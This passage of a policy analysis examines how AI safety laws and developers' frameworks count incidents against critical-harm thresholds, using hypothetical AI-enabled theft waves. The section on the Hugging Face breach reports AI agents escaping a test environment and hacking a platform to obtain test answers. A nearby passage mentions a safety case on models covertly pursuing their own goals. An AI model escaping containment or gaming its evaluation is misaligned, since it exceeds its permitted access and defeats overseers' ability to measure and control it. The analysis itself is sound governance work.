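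A more serious problem is that the total barely distinguishes dangerous models from ordinary ones. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model unable to complete a full simulated attack on a company's network would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year. If the legal test were $1 billion of accumulated losses, many widely used models could present a catastrophic risk, however well their developers guarded against the worst attacks. The threshold would then mostly identify popular models, though a legislature might want to include them.

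The minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber risk doesn't depend on these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it was reliably shown to complete a 32-step simulated attack at least some of the time, within a fixed limit on how much text it processes. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Because the test measures what a model can do, it is useful however incidents are counted, but it can't show whether one incident would exceed $1 billion.

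There was too little evidence to calculate the expected harm from biological weapons, because there are almost no modern attacks from which to estimate the number of attackers or their chance of success. Even with enough evidence, the same question about counting would arise, since twenty attacks that injure four people each add as much to the expected total as one attack that injures 80.

### How developers define severe harm

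Researchers and lawmakers measure harm differently, so it matters which definition a company uses in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. The five large American developers considered here (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) don't share one definition, and OpenAI uses two.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, is the clearest example of defining severe harm by single events. It covers harms including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident", but it doesn't define an incident. It also leaves out serious injuries, which SB 53 includes. The 80 people injured in the chemical example would therefore not meet the threshold for deaths, however the incidents are counted, though the word "including" leaves room for other severe harms.

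The number of attacks matters even in this framework. One of its risk levels for cyberattacks covers models that can "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks". Monitoring this ability is reasonable under the per-attacker reading, because more attacks mean more chances of a huge one. It would also help a developer that wanted to estimate the total.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's older and more general policy, sets a far higher threshold of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It doesn't require this harm to come from one event. The thefts would fall far below the threshold even if OpenAI counted their $2 billion total.

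Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI says it fully tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, which fits a sudden disaster better than thefts that accumulate over months. But OpenAI also expresses concern about models that greatly increase the number of ordinary cyberattacks, and about more frequent chemical and biological terrorism. The policy therefore seems to leave open whether repeated misuse counts as one incident or many.

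In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting this policy, so it may change soon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the policy on September 1, when it placed its Astra model in the highest category for cyber risk.

The April 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, also doesn't specify how to count repeated misuse. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons refer to "catastrophic" damage without giving a number of victims. The policy calls for a strong argument that a model doesn't make it significantly more likely that "individual users or small teams" will cause catastrophic harm. That wording suits the per-attacker reading because it concerns what one person or group could do. The policy has no separate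 threshold for cyberattacks, the kind of misuse in which many small losses are most likely to add up.

Google DeepMind comes closest to using totals. Its September 2025 framework, which Anterola and colleagues also quote, sets a threshold that a model reaches if it gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm can include the harm from many attacks, but the words "high impact" seem to exclude thefts of $1 million each. The threshold doesn't give an amount for "severe".

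That omission caused difficulties for outside reviewers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that one of its models couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company didn't define severe harm in that argument. Elsewhere it had described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

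One of their examples is a real, short failure with one cause and a very large number of victims. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the available assessment of Meta and xAI, scored twelve companies on how precisely they define acceptable risk. All twelve scored less than 25%, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. A company could score low whether it counts single events or totals, so the scores don't establish which approach Meta or xAI takes.

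| Framework | Severe harm | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident | Single incident, undefined |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Open |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Catastrophic" harm by individuals or small teams | Open, closer to per attacker |
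| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Expected harm at severe scale" | Closest to totals, with no amount |
| Meta and xAI | Little precision about acceptable risk | Not established |

A large developer has to assess the risk as SB 53 defines it, whatever definition its own policy uses. Repeating the words "single incident" doesn't show how it did so. It would be more useful to publish the chance that harm from any one attacker passes the threshold and the chance that the combined harm from all misuse does, with the assumptions about shared weaknesses behind each. Both figures rely on much the same estimates, and together they would show readers whether the reported risk is low because the model is safe or because each attacker's victims are counted separately.

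## What would have to be reported, and who gains from each count?

Whether the company has to report the thefts to the state, and by what day, depends on whether they are counted as one incident or many.

### When is a report due?

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Under the text in Counsel Stack, the developer need only give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York will require the same four items within 72 hours, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The federal FRONTIER bill also has a 72-hour limit.

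Suppose the thefts are spread evenly over 182 days, so the victims lose about $11 million a day, and the company learns of each loss immediately.

| Reading | Losses pass $1 billion | California report due | New York or federal report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Day 92 | Day 107 | Day 95 |
| Shared-cause | Day 146 | Day 161 | Day 149 |
| Per-attacker | Never | None | None |

Under the release reading, the company would have to file one report with each state. The thieves would take almost $1 billion more after day 92, but those thefts would not need a new report because they would belong to the same incident. In both states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but doesn't have to. The federal bill provides for amending reports "as necessary", which is less clearly optional.

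Under the shared-cause reading, the report would cover only the thefts disguised as security tests. The company would owe another report only if a different weakness also led to more than $1 billion in losses. Under the per-attacker reading, it would owe a report only if a single attacker caused losses above that threshold. The most damaging thief took $180 million, so the company would owe no report.

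The company would learn of many losses late or never, so it matters when the reporting period starts. In California, the company can argue that it has discovered nothing to report until it knows the thefts have passed the threshold. New York's period can start earlier, when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the company had confirmed $700 million of thefts by day 120, and had good reason to think it was missing at least a third of the total, it could reasonably believe that losses had passed $1 billion. That would start New York's 72-hour period, but arguably not California's 15-day period.

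Both states also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Unlike the thefts, the chemical attacks pose such a risk. Under the release reading, they become a critical safety incident with the 13th attack, which brings the number of injured to 52. If the company then learned that a 14th attacker was about to strike, it would have 24 hours to tell the authorities. Under the per-attacker reading, no attack injures more than four people, so the rule would never apply, though the company would probably call the police anyway.

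### What would silence cost?

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A broad count doesn't always lead to higher penalties.

Suppose three unrelated attackers each steal $1.2 billion in a single night, and the company reports none of it. Counting by attacker gives three unreported incidents, with maximum penalties of $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. If all three attacks followed from one release, counting by release gives one unreported incident, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in each state. Counting by attacker therefore benefits a company only while each attack is small.

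The count would matter much more under the FRONTIER bill, because each day of a continuing violation would be a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company knew of the losses as they happened but didn't report them until day 182, it would be 87 days late under the release reading and could owe up to $87 million. It would be 33 days late under the shared-cause reading and could owe up to $33 million. It would owe nothing under the per-attacker reading.

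### Nobody may know the total

The company can see what its agents did but usually not what the victims lost, and the victims may not know that the thief used AI. One bank might call the local police, another the FBI, and a third only its insurer. OES accepts reports from the public, but a robbed bank probably wouldn't think to send one.

Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry". The developer is often the only one who sees the dangerous use of its model and has the least incentive to report it. They add that a threshold is unworkable if it depends on data that nobody holds. This is a serious criticism of the release reading, which needs the most complete total.

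Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for escalating incidents on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The sexualized Grok images qualified only once the criteria allowed many images to be assessed together. Another case was a group of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the pattern, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that AI developers could not have found it even by sharing all their data. The connection between the thefts might also first appear in police or insurance records. The ten cases, which the researchers judged themselves, show how this could happen but not how often.

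A rule could instead require a report when the rate of harm rises abnormally, much as financial firms monitor their fraud losses. If banks normally suffered two thefts a day by AI agents, a rise to 11 could trigger a report within weeks, long before day 92, and nobody would have to decide how many incidents there had been. But this requires a reliable estimate of the normal rate, and Gomez and colleagues think too few AI incidents have been recorded to provide one yet.

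Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that incident reporting should produce information about a danger, so a law should not require the developer to have that information before it has to report. A reporting duty that begins only after a company establishes that losses reached $1 billion has this problem.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI policy research group, recommends more reliable ways to attribute the actions of AI agents and rules on what data developers must preserve. Both would help an investigator connect thefts to a model and add up the losses later, but they would help less with models whose weights have been published. New York's governor acknowledged part of this problem in a memo on signing the RAISE Act. According to the memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York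 Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a report about a model that an outsider has modified may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge.

From January 1, 2027, California's OES must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The thefts won't appear in it if they never qualify as a critical safety incident.

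### The Hugging Face breach

California officials have already had to apply the reporting threshold to a prominent case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the news site Mission Local.

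Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The breach doesn't settle how to count incidents, because the harm was too small even if everything the 700 agents did is added together. Arnold and Llerena note that it caused no injuries and limited financial damage, which rules out the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm. There were also no unrelated attackers, since all the agents were taking part in one company's test.

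The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer, came closer to fitting this breach, although Arnold and Llerena think its condition of materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. OES could have tried to use this category if it had wanted to read the law broadly. It didn't, which is slight evidence that it would also read "single incident" narrowly. But Attorney General Rob Bonta enforces SB 53, and he has announced a separate investigation into the hack.

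The FRONTIER bill would probably have required a report, because it treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. However, it doesn't define the term.

### Where one death is enough

According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the breach. Under the EU's AI Act, one death or serious harm to one person's health can make an incident serious, so each of the twenty chemical attacks would qualify by itself.

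Counting matters somewhat more for the thefts. The AI Act also covers serious harm to property but sets no minimum amount. The $60 million theft would very probably qualify and a $20,000 theft probably wouldn't, so a wave of only small thefts could still go unreported. Gomez and colleagues note that the act refers to risks that spread "at scale" but provides no method for detecting patterns.

A low threshold can also change which count a company prefers. If several hundred of the thefts were each serious enough to report, the company might prefer to count them as one incident and file one report. Under SB 53, it would prefer to count them as separate incidents and file none.

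### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER bill's emergency power to suspend or restrict a model could harm a company much more than a late report would. Under the U.S. House text, a company that disobeyed an order from the Secretary of Commerce could be fined $10 million a day, and people who disobeyed willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Because the power covers impending risks, the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for losses to reach $1 billion. By day 60 of the example, the thieves would have taken about $659 million. Under the release reading, the Secretary could act then, on a finding that losses were on course to pass the threshold about a month later. Under the shared-cause reading, the Secretary could make a similar finding by about day 120, when thefts through the one weakness would total about $824 million.

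The order could apply only to particular users, uses or channels of access, or last only until the company added a specified safeguard. For example, the Secretary could stop the company from accepting supposed security tests until it repaired the filters, while leaving the rest of the service running. The power would be less useful once a model's weights had been published. An order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting with it, but in practice it wouldn't stop a thief who already had a copy.

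Under the per-attacker reading, the Secretary would need to find a material risk that a single attacker would cause more than $1 billion of damage. The thefts would be some evidence that the model could steal successfully, but the largest took only $60 million. The Secretary would probably need test results showing that the model could cause far more damage.

A company might not always want to escape this power. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings.

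If the thefts weren't a catastrophic risk, officials who wanted to restrict the model because of them would need another legal power but wouldn't have to follow these steps. The company would be safer from this kind of order, but it would have less protection against other kinds of order.

### When would a company want a broad count?

A company has the clearest reason to want harms added together when a law excuses it from paying for very large ones. The Illinois General Assembly considered such a law in 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release.

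The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, from certain weapons or from crimes a model commits without meaningful human intervention. It didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. On the natural reading, then, the $2 billion of thefts would count as critical harm, and the robbed banks couldn't sue the company for carelessness alone. If a court counted each theft separately, none would reach $1 billion and every bank could still sue.

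So the company and its critics would swap arguments. The company would say that the thefts were one enormous harm from one model, and the banks would say that they were 2,000 ordinary losses. A broad count would also have the strange result that a company could be sued if its model was used to steal $900 million but not if it was used to steal $2 billion. A bank robbed on day 10 might have a good claim until day 91, when total losses reached $1 billion, and then lose it because of thefts from other banks. The text doesn't address that situation.

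The people injured in the chemical attacks would keep their claims under either count, because even all 80 injuries together are fewer than 100. The banks might well lose their lawsuits even without the bill, because the company tried to prevent the thefts. But a weak claim is worth more to a bank than a confidential report to OES that is exempt from California's public records law.

OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page lists no vote up to May 22, 2026, when the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee. About six weeks later, the governor signed SB 315, which includes reporting duties and the single-incident requirement.

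The FRONTIER bill similarly protects the independent organizations that would assess the largest developers' safety measures. A licensed organization would be immune from claims for losses from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, so the exception wouldn't help the banks.

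This immunity and the developer's duty to report use the same definition of catastrophic risk in the same bill, so a judge would find it hard to give "single incident" a different meaning for each. If the release counted as the incident, the company would have to report the thefts, but the banks couldn't sue an assessor that had carelessly approved the company's safeguards. Counting each attacker's thefts as a separate incident would remove both the duty and the immunity.

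### Who could settle the question?

The California legislature could settle this most directly by defining an incident or stating which harms to add together. OES probably can't, because its power to make regulations under the reporting section is limited to designating federal rules that developers may follow instead of California's. It could still publish its view. Courts often give an agency's interpretation some weight, but they would decide the meaning themselves.

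A court will rule on the question only if somebody brings a case. The attorney general could sue a company for failing to report a wave of thefts, but would first have to establish the total, and the penalty for one violation would be at most $1 million. The company might prefer to pay or settle rather than litigate the meaning of two words. The question could therefore remain open for years even if such a wave occurred.

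California is considering larger changes. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that include more incident reporting, state safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), does not mention aggregation or define an incident. Expanded reporting could make the count less important if companies had to report events well below the present threshold. But the count would matter more than it does now if the legislature used the existing definition of catastrophic risk for the shutdown power.

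OES also has some discretion in how it handles incident information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the choices California makes in carrying out SB 53. OES could look for patterns in voluntary reports and reports from the public, even if no single event passed the threshold. This wouldn't change what companies must report, but OES would at least be trying to find the total.

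New York has an easier route because its new AI office can make regulations. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department supervises banks and insurers, so it may hear from some of the victims as well as the developer. As of early December 2026, the office doesn't appear to have proposed a rule on aggregation. A court could strike down a rule that read "single incident" too broadly, since a regulation can't override the statute. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

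Congress could settle the question nationally by adding a definition to the FRONTIER bill. If it passed the bill without one, then under the per-attacker reading the company wouldn't have to report the 2,000 thefts to the federal government, and a state probably couldn't pass a new law requiring a report. The bill's bar on new state obligations covers reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and that phrase has no $1 billion threshold.
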